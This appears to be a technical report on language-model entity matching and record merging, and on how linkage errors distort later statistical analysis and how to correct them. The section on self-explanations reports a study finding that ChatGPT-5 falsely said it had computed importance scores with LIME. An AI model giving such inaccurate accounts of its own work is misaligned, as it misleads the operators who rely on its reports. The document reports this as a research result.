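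The remedy that worked was a new threshold, chosen using records whose correct matches were known. The researchers picked the threshold with the highest recall among those at least as precise as using the first record alone, then tested it on other records. Recall was 1.3 to 2.1 times as high in five models and about the same in Qwen3-32B. They detected no loss of precision, but the test was too small to rule out a loss of several points in some models.

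The multiples sound large because recall was low to begin with. Mistral-24B's rose from 1.6 to 2.9 percent. Han and colleagues found that the two methods differed mainly in how readily they accepted a match, so an operator who shows only one record might get part of the gain by adjusting the threshold for accepting one.

Other remedies helped less. Using a separate threshold for each cluster size worked no better than using a single threshold. Rechecking the members of growing clusters against the first record required about a quarter more model calls and left F1 unchanged. Instructing models to look for evidence of a different company raised the false match rate in two models.

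A threshold also requires a usable score. In clusters of eight or more records, Qwen2.5-32B gave a probability of at least 0.9999 to 83 percent of its wrong decisions. To set a threshold among scores this close together, the operator needs the unrounded values inside the model, which an open model provides. The Claude models didn't provide probabilities, so Han and colleagues asked each question three times and counted the answers.

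### Which values survive

The records in a cluster usually differ somewhere, so the program must choose which values to keep in the merged record, often called the golden record. Specialists call this step data fusion and its instructions survivorship rules. IBM's software for master data (an organisation's central records of customers, suppliers and products) can keep the value that is newest, longest, most frequent or from the most trusted source. Oracle's *Survivorship Rules* includes one rule that keeps the most recently updated value and another that keeps the oldest.

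Each rule can preserve an earlier mistake. After the wrong repair, N2 and S1 both list Newcastle upon Tyne, so the guess looks like confirmation from a second source, and the "most frequent" rule favours it. If the program stamped the repaired row with the current date, the "newest" rule favours it too.

Because the rules usually work field by field, a false merge can also create a company that doesn't exist. Suppose transitive closure has put N1, N2 and S1 in one cluster and the program keeps the longest value in each field. The merged record takes its name, "Tarnbrook Valve Services Ltd", from N2 and its town, "Newcastle-under-Lyme", from N1. Both values are real and correctly spelled, but no supplier has both.

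A language model can choose the values instead. Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026), in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, tested this on conflicting lists of book authors, film details and flight times, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. The model did better than four established methods, including majority voting. It has the advantage of being able to recognise "J.R.R. Tolkien" and "John Ronald Reuel Tolkien" as the same author. Voting for one value also fails when several are correct, as with a book that has two authors.

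On the book data, prompts that named the type of record did much better than general ones. Telling the model to use only values that appear in the sources sometimes lowered the score when it was the only constraint. A program can enforce this rule more reliably by checking that each value in the merged record occurs in at least one member of the cluster. This check would reject an invented tax number, but not a real one from the wrong company.

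In other systems, the model sets up the rules and ordinary software applies them. Steiner and Bizer (2026), in *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.2 configure a whole pipeline for about $10 per project. The model also wrote the validation data that the system used to choose between rules, so if it recalled a fact incorrectly, the system could choose a rule that reproduces the mistake. The finished data sets were about as large and complete as those from pipelines that graduate students designed, but size and completeness don't show whether the values kept after merging are correct.

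### Why a merge is hard to reverse

The merged supplier's £55,000 total doesn't show that it consists of £25,000 and £30,000. Running the matcher again can't separate the two suppliers, because its only input is the merged record.

How much a system keeps after a merge depends on its design. According to Stibo Systems' *Golden Records Survivorship Rules*, the company's software by default keeps the older of two merged records and deactivates the younger. Under its trusted-source rule, the software doesn't copy values from untrusted sources to the merged record, called the golden record. *Configuring Survivorship Rules* adds that if someone deletes a value in the trusted source, the golden record still keeps that value. A correction made by deleting a wrong value can therefore fail to reach the golden record.

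A safer design leaves the original records unchanged and treats the merged record as a view of them. *DataRecycle* (2026) describes a system that collects figures from the web, displays one value from each group of consistent ones, and keeps all the supporting records for inspection. The operator also needs a table that links each original record to its merged one. *Autonomous ETL Pipelines for Salesforce M&A Consolidation* (2026) notes that this table lets people trace any value in the merged data back to its source. With the originals and the table, a program could restore N2 and S1 as separate rows and recalculate both payment totals.

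Even then, the files have usually changed since the merge. If a clerk has entered a new £10,000 payment under the merged supplier, the stored originals don't show which company received it. Other records may have joined the cluster because N2 was in it, as in the intruder test, and removing N2 would leave them there. Whoever splits the cluster has to check every record and payment added after the false merge.

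## What the errors do to later analysis, and how far it can be corrected

An analyst who receives a linked file usually treats every link in it as correct. Suppose the head office wants to know whether larger suppliers earn more from the company. One file has each supplier's number of employees and another has the payments, so the analyst links the two and fits a straight line. In reality, each additional employee goes with another £2,000 in payments. If 10 percent of the links are false and the errors are random, the fitted line will have a slope of only about £1,800 per employee.

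### Why false links flatten a slope

Let *x* be the number of employees, *q* the share of links that are false and *m* the average payment over all suppliers. For correct links, the average payment at *x* employees is *a* + *bx*, where *b* is the true slope. A false link attaches some other supplier's payment, which has nothing to do with *x*, so the average there is *m*. The linked file mixes the two:

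average payment at *x* = (1 − *q*)(*a* + *bx*) + *qm*

Only the term (1 − *q*)*bx* changes with *x*, so the slope is (1 − *q*)*b*, or 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in the example. The correlation also shrinks by a factor of 1 − *q*, and the share of variation that the line explains shrinks by the square of that factor. If the number of employees explains 50 percent of the variation in payments, the analyst will find about 40 percent.

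This result assumes that false links are equally common among small and large suppliers, that the payment wrongly linked to a supplier is unrelated to that supplier's size, and that the correctly linked suppliers are typical of all the suppliers that appear in both files. The formula is also for a straight line with one explanatory variable. With several variables, errors in one can also distort the estimates for the others.

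More data doesn't solve the problem. In a very large file, the analyst might report a slope of 1.80 with a margin of error of 0.02, a range that excludes the true value.

The same factor appears in studies of cause and effect. Suppose one file records who received a treatment and another records later outcomes. Robach, Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Record Linkage*, proved that the estimated effect is, on average, the effect among the linked people multiplied by one minus the expected share of false links. Their proof assumes, among other things, that both files are random samples of one population and that false links don't mostly join treated people to untreated ones. Those links do the most harm, because they count an untreated person's outcome as a result of the treatment.

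### What missed matches do

Missed matches leave suppliers out of the analysis. If they drop out at random, the slope is still right on average, only less precise. But this is rarely the case, because records with unusual details are easier to link. *Causal Record Linkage* gives the example of a health study of women aged 25 to 45, where white women aged 30 to 35 might be missing from the linked data because their profiles are too common to link with confidence.

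Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, describe a software package that links files and checks the result. They split the total error in a slope into two parts:

- Selection is the slope among the correctly linked records minus the true slope.
- Contamination is the slope in the whole linked file minus the slope among the correctly linked records.

Selection and contamination can partly cancel. If the true slope is 2 but the correctly linked suppliers have a slope of 2.2, selection adds 0.2. If 10 percent of the links are also false at random, contamination subtracts 0.22, and the estimate is 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98, which is almost right despite two serious faults in the file. A stricter matching threshold would remove false links and push the estimate up towards 2.2, further from the true slope.

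The FlexRL paper shows this trade-off with two waves of an Italian household survey, from 2012 and 2014. In Emilia-Romagna, the survey's own identifiers link the records of the 898 people who took part in both waves. The researchers linked the waves without these identifiers, using details such as year of birth, sex and occupation. They then estimated how the retirement age people expected in 2014 depended on the age they had expected in 2012. With a low threshold, false links distorted the slope. With a very high one, the remaining people were too unlike the full group. A threshold in between gave a slope closer to the one from the true links, but it kept only 282 links. Of these, 16 percent were false, which left correct links for only 26 percent of the 898 people.

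### Why a model's errors need not be random

A matcher confuses records because they look alike, and companies or people with similar names often have other things in common. Tarnbrook Valves and Tarnbrook Valve Services are both in the valve trade, so they may have similar prices and staff numbers. Families that share a surname often share a region or an ethnic background. If a matcher mixes up two such records, the payment it attaches is wrong but may be roughly the right size.

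The general formula allows for this. If employee numbers have the same average and spread among correct and false links, the slope in the linked file is

(1 − *q*) × slope among correct links + *q* × slope among false links.

Random errors make the second slope zero. If it is 1 instead, the analyst in the example finds a slope of 1.9. If it is −1, because the matcher tends to link small firms to the large groups they are named after, the analyst finds 1.7.

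False links can also be more common among records with low or high values of a variable. Bukke and Slawski (2025), in *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis*, simulated 1,000 linked records with a true slope of −1, in which nearly all the false links were among records with low values of *x*. About 30 percent of the links were false, so the simple formula predicts a slope of −0.7. The slope estimated from the linked data was about −0.88, because the false links swapped outcomes among records with low values of *x*, and most of the swapped outcomes were therefore close to the correct ones.

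In this simulation, the pattern in the errors made them less harmful, but an analyst can't count on that. Yang and colleagues showed with renamed tables that models repair the records of well-known entities better than those of obscure ones. If the same is true of matching, the files on large and small suppliers would have different error rates, and the measured difference between the two groups could shrink, grow or change direction.

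### One wrong merge and a market's concentration

False links usually weaken a relationship between two variables, but they can make other statistics larger. Economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the market shares in percent. Suppose one supplier has 20 percent of a market, another has 15 percent, and 13 others have 5 percent each. The index is

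20² + 15² + 13 × 5² = 400 + 225 + 325 = 950.

If the pipeline wrongly merges the two largest suppliers into one with a 35 percent share, the index rises by 600 points to 35² + 325 = 1,550. In general, merging two suppliers with shares *s* and *t* adds 2*st*, because (*s* + *t*)² = *s*² + *t*² + 2*st*.

The size of the suppliers therefore matters far more than the number of errors. Wrongly merging two suppliers with 0.1 percent each would add only 0.02 points to the index, but a single false merge of two large suppliers, among thousands of correct merges, could make the published index badly wrong. Models may also be more likely to wrongly merge large suppliers, since these tend to have many records and models accept more false matches as clusters grow.

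Missed matches lower the index. If the pipeline splits the supplier with a 20 percent share into two halves, the index falls by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 points. Even if there were as many wrong merges as wrong splits, their effects would cancel only by chance.

### When some groups have more errors than others

Suppose a hospital links its patients to a death register and counts everyone without a match as alive. Two groups of patients both have a true death rate of 10 percent. The matcher finds 95 percent of the deaths in the first group but only 80 percent in the second, perhaps because many names in the second group have several spellings in Latin letters. The hospital will report death rates of 9.5 and 8 percent, and the second group will seem healthier. If the first group makes up four-fifths of the patients, overall recall is 92 percent, which doesn't show the difference in recall between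 the groups.

In *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (2026), Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues looked for such differences in four Indiana health databases. They compared the decisions of a conventional matcher, based on Fellegi and Sunter's method, with those of people who had reviewed 62,000 pairs. Recall ranged from 0.70 to 0.97 across age groups and, according to the abstract, from 0.85 to 0.99 across racial groups. The results section gives the lowest figure for race as 0.58. This is probably 0.85 with its digits swapped, because a recall of 0.58 would limit F1 to 0.73, and the study reports no F1 below 0.85 for any racial group.

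These ranges combine differences between groups with differences between databases. Recall was lower in the newborn records than in the statewide health exchange for Asian, Black and white patients, and within the newborn records the racial groups had fairly similar results. The study may also understate the gaps. A pair counted toward a racial group only if both records gave the same race, and race was missing from 62 percent of the exchange's records. People with incomplete or contradictory records, who are probably the hardest to match, therefore dropped out of the comparison.

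*The Impact of Data Linkage Errors on Health and Social Research* (Monchka, Gedara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications that examined how linkage errors affected later results. Eleven reported a considerable impact, for example on death or disease rates and on hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an event occurs in two groups. False matches made effects look smaller. Missed matches made estimates less precise and left out some groups more than others. The review doesn't show that 11 out of 13 linked studies have a serious problem, because 13 publications is a small number and researchers who write about linkage errors probably choose cases where they expect the errors to matter.

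### Evidence from language models that label texts

The Indiana study and the review concern conventional linkage. Some evidence on language models comes from a related task, in which a model sorts texts into categories and a researcher uses the labels as data. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They counted a conclusion as wrong if it differed from the one reached with human labels.

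| Labels from | Wrong conclusions overall | Found a difference where there was none | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random choice | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

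The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a statistically significant difference under human labels, so it isn't the share of the 2,361 conclusions that were wrong. Errors were especially common when the result from human labels was close to the significance threshold, where changing a few labels could change whether it was significant. However, many conclusions were also wrong when the human labels gave a clear result.

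Labels with high F1 scores could still lead to wrong conclusions. In one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 did so half the time. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of the difference was off by 41 percent on average.

Being able to choose the model and prompt also makes it easier for researchers to find the result they want. For 94 percent of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. An analyst can do something similar by linking the same files with several matchers and reporting the most interesting result.

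The percentages don't apply to matching, and the models tested are from the GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation. But a match decision is also a label, "same" or "different", that a model gives to a pair of texts. If matching errors are more common in one group than in another, they can create or hide a difference between the groups in the same way.

### Dividing by the share of correct links

Analysts can correct some of this damage, but they need information that a finished list of merged records doesn't contain. The simplest correction reverses the slope formula. If the analyst knows that 10 percent of the links are false and the errors are random, dividing the estimated slope of 1.8 by 0.9 recovers the true slope of 2.

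The hard part is estimating the share of false links. Robach and colleagues include two ways to do this in FlexRL. The first uses the matcher's scores. If the accepted links have an average probability of 0.98 of being correct, about 2 percent should be false. The second adds invented records to one of the files. These records can't have a true match, so any link to them is false, and the number of such links indicates how many links between real records are false.

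In the Italian survey, 16 percent of the links were false, but the estimate from the scores was 2 percent and the estimate from the invented records was 10 percent. The first estimate was probably far too low because the linkage model treats sex and occupation as unrelated when they are associated. With 16 percent random false links, a true slope of 2 would appear as 1.68. Correcting it with the 2 percent estimate (dividing by 0.98) would raise it only to 1.71, and correcting it with the 10 percent estimate (dividing by 0.90) would raise it to 1.87.

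The first estimate requires the person who links the files to pass on the score of every accepted link. The second requires that person to rerun the linkage with the invented records, since the analyst usually doesn't have the original files. A language model's scores may be even less reliable than those in the Italian example. In Han and colleagues' experiment with growing clusters, one model gave near-certain scores to most of its wrong decisions about large clusters, so an estimate based on those scores would count hardly any of those decisions as false. Checking a sample of links is a safer way to estimate the error rate.

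### Reweighting for missed matches

Selection needs a separate correction, in which the analyst can give more weight to linked records that resemble the missing ones. If the matcher links 90 percent of suppliers with distinctive names but only 50 percent of those with common names, each linked supplier with a common name gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and the others get 1/0.9 ≈ 1.1. For this to work, whoever links the files has to pass on the unmatched records, or at least their relevant details.

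Reweighting can correct only for differences recorded in the data. If suppliers with common names also differ in some way that appears in neither file, the weights can't correct for that difference. Robach and colleagues point out that these methods also can't remove the effect of false links. They therefore suggest setting a fairly strict threshold to keep false links rare, then correcting for selection. This requires a large file, since a strict threshold can discard most of the true matches, as it did in the Italian survey. If analysts can't control the share of false links, they advise treating the results with caution or giving up the analysis.

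### Giving doubtful links less weight

A mixture model treats the linked file as a blend of correct and false links and estimates which is which. Bukke and Slawski's version works in a loop:

1. The program fits the line as if all the links were correct.
2. It calculates the probability that each link is correct, based on the match score and on how well the payment fits the line.
3. It fits the line again, using these probabilities as weights.
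4. It repeats the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose a link has a 90 percent chance of being correct according to its match score, but it gives a supplier with 10 employees a payment of £400,000. Let the line make such a payment very unlikely for a firm of this size, with a probability density of 0.001, while the density among all suppliers is 0.05. The probability that the link is correct falls to

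0.9 × 0.001 / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15,

and the link has little influence on the next line.

The basic version assumes that false links are unrelated to the variables in the analysis. Bukke and Slawski extended it so that the chance of a false link can depend on *x*. The table shows how the versions performed in their simulation, where most false links were at low values of *x*.

| Analysis | Average slope (true value −1) | 95% intervals that contained the true slope |
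|---|---|---|
| All links taken as correct | −0.88 | 0% |
| Basic mixture model | −1.02 | 68% |
| Extended mixture model | −1.00 | 98% |

The extended version takes longer, up to a few minutes for 1,000 records, and the time grows with the square of the number of records. It also assumes that the analyst has chosen the right kind of line. A small supplier that really did receive £400,000 looks just like a false link, so the method may give true exceptions too little weight and make the data seem to fit the analyst's model better than they do.

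The person who links the files can help by passing on a match score for each link, the block it came from, an estimate of the overall share of false links, or a list of links that are certainly correct, such as those between suppliers whose tax numbers agree in both files. Without any of this, the analyst can still use the method by assuming that every link is equally likely to be false. If a language model answers only "yes" or "no", the analyst has to make that assumption unless the operator also saves a score.

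### Analysing several possible versions of the file

A single linked file doesn't show how uncertain its links are. Record S1 might belong with N1, with N2 or with neither, but the file shows only one of these possibilities. Some statistical matchers can instead produce many plausible files, in which each possibility appears roughly in proportion to its estimated probability. The analyst fits the line in each file and averages the slopes. The variance of this average is the average of the slope's variance within each file, plus (1 + 1/*M*) times the variance of the slopes between files, where *M* is the number of files.

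For example, suppose five files give slopes of 1.7, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.9, each with a standard error of 0.1. The average is 1.8. The variance within the files is 0.01 and the variance between them is 0.005, so the total variance is 0.01 + 1.2 × 0.005 = 0.016. The standard error therefore rises to about 0.13.

The wider margin reflects the uncertainty better, but the average slope is still 1.8, because every version contains false links that flatten it. *Regression Analysis After Bipartite Bayesian Record Linkage* (Hu and Reiter, 2025) measured the consequences in simulations with two files of 500 records. In a difficult case, with many errors and only half the records appearing in both files, the 90 percent intervals contained the true slope only 40 percent of the time.

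Hu and Reiter therefore fitted a mixture model in each version before averaging, which brought the figure close to 90 percent in all their scenarios. When *x* explained only 30 percent of the variation in the outcome, the method was worse at telling true links from false ones and needed some links known to be correct. Whoever links the files has to supply all the versions, plus either a confidence score for each link or a set of links known to be correct.

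Running a language model several times with different prompts also produces several files, but these may not show the full uncertainty. If the model makes the same mistake every time, every file will contain it. Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they learn from much of the same text and tend to make related errors.

### Repeating the errors on purpose

An analyst can correct for false links with a bootstrap, which recalculates an estimate on many artificial versions of the data, in this case versions with more false links added. Suppose the slope in the linked file is 1.8 and an estimated 10 percent of the links are false. A program swaps payments among a random 10 percent of the suppliers and fits the line again. After 1,000 repetitions, the average slope is about 1.62. The added errors lowered the slope by 0.18, so the analyst adds 0.18 to the original estimate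 and gets 1.98. This is still slightly too low because the program started from a file that already contained errors.

The method also works when errors aren't random, if the analyst knows what the real ones look like. If the matcher mainly confuses firms in the same trade, the analyst can have the program swap payments only within trades. The slope will then probably fall less, and the correction will be smaller. The person who links the files therefore has to give the analyst the estimated share of false links and, for each record, the other candidates that the matcher could have confused with it. If these candidates are missing or the estimated share is wrong, the correction will be wrong too.

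### Checking a sample and subtracting the bias

The most general correction compares some of the model's results with correct ones. Someone draws a random sample of the linked suppliers and finds the right payment for each. The analyst subtracts the right payment from the linked one and fits a line relating these differences to the number of employees. For correct links the difference is zero. For random false links it falls by 2 on average for each additional employee, because the right payment rises with size and the linked one doesn't. With 10 percent false links, the line through all the differences has a slope of about −0.2. Subtracting this from the slope of 1.8 estimated from the linked data gives the correct slope of 2.

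This works even if the errors follow a pattern that nobody has identified, since the sample measures their effect directly. It requires only a random sample and correct checks. The same procedure works for wrong repairs and for labels.

In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) tested this correction on descriptions of bills in the US Congress. Models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini labelled each bill's topic, and the researchers estimated how topics depended on factors such as the sponsor's party. They could check the estimates because trained people had already labelled all the bills. Without a correction, the estimates were often badly biased and varied considerably with the model and the prompt. The researchers then repeatedly drew samples of 5,000 bills and corrected the estimates using human labels for only 250 bills in each sample. The corrected estimates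 had almost no bias, and their 95 percent intervals contained the right value about 95 percent of the time.

An analyst with 250 correct labels could also use only those. In Ludwig and colleagues' test, this always gave less accurate estimates on average than the corrected model labels. The corrected labels do better because they cover many more bills, and the checked sample only has to measure the model's errors. The advantage depends on those errors being small compared with the variation in the topic. If the model is often wrong, measuring its errors takes as many checks as measuring the topic directly.

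Baumann and colleagues came to a less favourable conclusion. They compared 21 ways of using human labels, which differed in how they chose the texts for people to label, which model they used, and whether they corrected its errors. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels worked best on average and led to wrong conclusions about 20 percent of the time. When there was no real difference, simply mixing human and model labels produced a false one in 30 to 38 percent of cases. Statistical corrections reduced this rate substantially, in one method to the intended 5 percent, but they missed many more real differences than simple mixing did, by up to 60 percentage points. Adding labels from a strong model could help when researchers could get only very few human labels.

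The difference in tasks is a more likely reason for the two studies' disagreement than the difference in how they measured success. The topic of a bill is fairly easy to recognise from its description, whereas Baumann and colleagues included tasks in which the models' average F1 was only about 0.2. Ludwig and colleagues measured how close the estimates were to the right value, while Baumann and colleagues measured whether a test gave the right result. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because an unbiased and more precise estimate should also detect more real differences. An analyst can find out which estimate is more precise for a particular data set by calculating both and comparing their standard errors.

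Links are harder to check than labels. A person can label a bill by reading its description, but to correct a false link, they have to find the supplier's true record among thousands or establish that there isn't one. Checking only accepted links also won't uncover missed matches, so some checks have to start from records the matcher left unlinked. The person who links the files has to give the analyst the sampled records, their correct matches and each record's probability of being sampled. If privacy rules prevent the analyst from seeing names and addresses, only the person who linked the files can do the checks.

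## Whether a model's explanation reflects how it decided

A matcher's reasons for its decisions help an operator find errors only if they reflect how it decided. An operator may hope to rely on them because checking a link against the real world takes time, while a language model can give its reasons in the same reply as its decision, with little extra computation.

Teofili and colleagues use two camera records to illustrate the kinds of explanation they studied:

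- Record 1: Model: Nikon D850, Sensor: Full-frame CMOS
- Record 2: Model: Nikon D750, Sensor: CMOS

The matcher correctly decides that these are different cameras. One way to explain this is to score each feature, which can be a whole field or a single word, by how much it contributed to the decision. With single words, "D850" might get 0.8, "D750" 0.6 and "Full-frame" 0.1. The other way is to give a counterfactual, the smallest change that would flip the answer. Here, that could be changing "D850" to "D750".

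The matcher can produce either kind of explanation itself, which is called a self-explanation. A separate program can also produce either kind by changing the records and checking whether the matcher's answer changes. These are called post-hoc explanations.

### Plausible, faithful and correct

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a reader, and faithful if it names the features that determined the decision. A decision can still be wrong when its explanation is both plausible and faithful.

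Suppose a model wrongly matches N2 with the repaired S1 and explains that the two names are almost the same. A reviewer would probably accept this. But if the operator deletes the town from both records and the model then answers "no", the match depended on the town, which the explanation left out. A faithful explanation would have named the town. The match would still be wrong, but the reviewer would have a reason to check the repair log and might find that the town was a guess.

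### What the models gave as reasons

In their matching tests on ten data sets, Teofili and colleagues also had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 explain each decision. They used three prompts. The plain prompt described the two kinds of explanation and the format of the reply. Another included an instruction to reason step by step, and a third added ten solved pairs with explanations. The researchers didn't explain how to calculate the scores in any of the prompts, because they wanted to know what models produce on their own.

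If the scores reflect how a model decides, they shouldn't change much when the prompt changes. The researchers compared the rankings of fields using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. Between pairs of prompts, tau averaged 0.61 to 0.66 for ChatGPT-5, 0.29 to 0.66 for Llama and 0.31 to 0.37 for Claude. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.35 means that two prompts agree on which of two fields mattered more about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Part of the disagreement may arise because a new prompt can also change how the model decides.

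In an earlier version of the study, Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their scores, and examined 20 answers from each. ChatGPT-5 most often answered that it had run LIME, a method that repeatedly deletes random words from the input, records the model's answer each time and fits a linear formula to the results. It had not run LIME, and some of its answers described the values as "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a simple comparison of the fields and said it had not run LIME. Llama named different methods for different records, including word similarity and differences between values.

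ChatGPT-5's account of its method is plausible but false. However, 20 answers per model is a small sample, and a false account doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. The published version leaves this experiment out.

### Two tests of an explanation

To test the scores, the researchers removed the highest-ranked features from every pair, starting with the top 10 percent and going up to 90 percent, and had the model decide again each time. If the ranking is faithful, F1 should drop sharply after the first few removals. It might fall from 0.95 to 0.2 once the top tenth of the features is gone. With a poor ranking, it might still be 0.8 when half of them are gone. The faithfulness score is the area under the curve of F1 against the share of features removed, so a lower score means a more faithful ranking.

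Testing a counterfactual is simpler. The researchers made the proposed change and asked the model again. Validity is the share of proposed changes that flip the answer, so at a validity of 0.75, a quarter of them fail to.

### Methods that change the records

*Effective Explanations for Entity Resolution Models* (Teofili, 2022) introduced CERTA, a method for producing post-hoc explanations. To explain why the Nikon records don't match, CERTA searches the first record's file for a support record, meaning one that the matcher does match with the second record, such as another listing of the D750. CERTA then copies fields from the support record into the D850 record, one at a time and in combination, and reruns the matcher after each change.

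Suppose copying the model name flips the answer, copying the sensor doesn't, and copying both does. CERTA scores each field by the share of flips that included it. The model name was part of both flips and scores 1, while the sensor was part of one and scores 0.5. CERTA also measures how often changing a set of fields is enough to flip the answer. If copying the model name alone flips it with nine out of ten support records, that set scores 0.9. The counterfactual is the set with the highest score, or the smallest such set if several tie.

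*CERTEM* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with two beer records that an older matcher had scored at 0.02, a confident non-match. Changing the beer's name in one record raised the score to 0.58, above the usual match threshold of 0.5. Changing the name in the other record raised it to 0.49, just below the threshold.

Lemon, the method in *LEMON* (Barlaug, 2021), can also score single words. It creates hundreds of altered versions of a record pair by deleting some words and copying others into the opposite record. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the matcher's score from these changes, and uses each word's weight in the formula as its influence. Non-matches need the copying because two clearly different records still look different after losing a few words. Lemon explains each record separately while keeping the other fixed, because the effect of deleting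 "Nikon" from one record depends on whether "Nikon" is still in the other.

These methods are expensive with a language model because the model has to make another decision for every altered pair. By default, Lemon creates at least 500 altered versions of each record, or 1,000 for a pair. Peeters and colleagues paid about 0.006 cents per decision for GPT-4o-mini in August 2024. At that price, a million decisions would cost $60, and explaining them all with Lemon would cost at least $60,000. With a cheaper model, explaining the decisions would still cost at least 1,000 times as much as making them.

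Teofili and colleagues therefore built a hybrid called Ellmer, which uses self-explanations to decide what to test. It collects the top features from all three prompts and keeps those that appear most often, normally half of the fields or five words. If their total score is too low, it adds more. A method such as CERTA or Lemon then changes only these features. In the study's results, Ellmer used between a tenth and a hundredth as many tokens as the full methods, although the abstract gives the reduction as at most tenfold.

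Because of this design, if all three self-explanations for N2 and S1 rank the town low, Ellmer may never change the town and so can't detect that it was decisive.

### How the explanations scored

The table shows the average results for Claude 4.6 Sonnet when the explanations dealt with single words. Minun, another post-hoc method, searches for the shortest series of word changes that flips the answer.

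| Explanation | Faithfulness (lower is better) | Validity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation, plain prompt | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Self-explanation, step-by-step reasoning | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Self-explanation, ten examples | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Lemon | 0.06 | – |
| Minun | – | 0.89 |
| CERTA | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Ellmer with Lemon | 0.09 | – |
| Ellmer with Minun | – | 0.87 |
| Ellmer with CERTA | 0.05 | 1.00 |

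ChatGPT-5 showed a similar gap when the explanations covered whole fields. Its self-explanations had faithfulness scores between 0.15 and 0.24, where lower is better, compared with 0.03 to 0.09 for the post-hoc methods and Ellmer. On the invented records with 105 fields, they did much worse, at 0.61 to 0.69, while CERTA scored 0.14. Llama's self-explanations averaged between 0.20 and 0.32.

Including examples in the prompt improved ChatGPT-5's field scores from 0.23 to 0.15. For Claude, the choice of prompt made a statistically significant difference in only two of twelve comparisons.

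Some of the study's other numbers are unreliable because they appear twice under different headings. The validity of self-explanations about whole fields is identical for ChatGPT-5 and Llama on all ten data sets with all three prompts. Two different models are very unlikely to produce the same 30 numbers, so at least one set was probably copied by mistake. The faithfulness scores of the post-hoc methods and Ellmer have the same problem. Llama's scores for fields are identical to its scores for words, and ChatGPT-5's scores for words are identical to Claude's scores for fields.

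The results quoted above for Claude and ChatGPT-5 are not among these duplicates, and they are enough to show that the post-hoc methods scored better. But the duplicates weaken any comparison between models, including the study's finding that the quality of post-hoc explanations hardly depends on the model.

Two headings may be swapped in another chart, which shows the share of total importance that each model assigns to the fields it changes in its own counterfactual. The chart gives 72 to 78 percent for ChatGPT-5 and 28 to 43 percent for Claude, but the text describes Claude as the more consistent of the two. Llama's share, 6 to 34 percent, doesn't fit a consistent model either way.

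The same share was 45 to 50 percent for CERTA, so one commercial model's self-explanations were more consistent on this measure than CERTA's. That doesn't make them more faithful, because a model that has just called a field important can change the same field in its counterfactual whether or not the field affected the decision.

### How fair the comparison is

The post-hoc methods had an advantage because they work the same way as both tests, by changing records and checking how the answer changes. CERTA's validity is perfect by design because it proposes only changes already found to flip the answer. Lemon estimates the effect of removing words, and the faithfulness test also works by removing words.

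The prompts asked for a change that would reverse the decision, but about a quarter of Claude's word changes did not reverse it. An operator who wants to know what would have changed a decision therefore has good reason to distrust the self-explanations, although the choice of tests accounts for part of the gap.

The faithfulness scores are also hard to interpret on their own. Removing words in random order would lower F1 too, but the study doesn't report by how much, so it is unclear how much better a score of 0.18 is than guessing.

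F1 can also fall for reasons unrelated to the ranking. *Landmark Explanation* warns that deleting random words from both records can produce incoherent records and biased explanations. If a model receives only fragments of two records, it may answer "no" because too little is left to compare.

For confident non-matches, the test has the opposite problem, because removing features is unlikely to change the matcher's score, as Barlaug points out. The answer stays "no" however the explanation ranks the features, so the test can hardly distinguish a good explanation from a bad one. Most pairs in a real file are non-matches, although the most misleading ones, such as the two Nikon cameras, could look like matches once their model numbers are removed.

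Validity does not depend on the size of the change. Replacing the whole D850 record with a copy of the D750 record would almost certainly flip the answer, but a reviewer would not learn from it which detail mattered.

Post-hoc explanations can be inconsistent and difficult to read. CERTA's ranking of fields often disagreed with the ranking obtained by averaging its scores for the words in each field, with an average tau of only 0.15 to 0.35. Benassi, Contalbo and colleagues argue in *Explaining Entity Matching Models with CREW* that methods such as Lemon and CERTA focus on faithfulness at the expense of clarity.

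### Explanations of wrong decisions

Reviewers need explanations most when a decision is wrong, so Teofili and colleagues compared how faithful explanations were for correct and wrong decisions. The table shows how much worse the faithfulness score was for wrong decisions.

| Self-explanations from | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
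| ChatGPT-5 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 | at most 0.05 |

Claude's self-explanations were much less faithful when its decision was wrong than when it was right. Someone who checked them only on correct matches would overestimate how faithful they are on errors. Adding ten solved pairs with explanations to the prompt closed most of this gap. CERTA and Ellmer showed almost no gap for any of the models.

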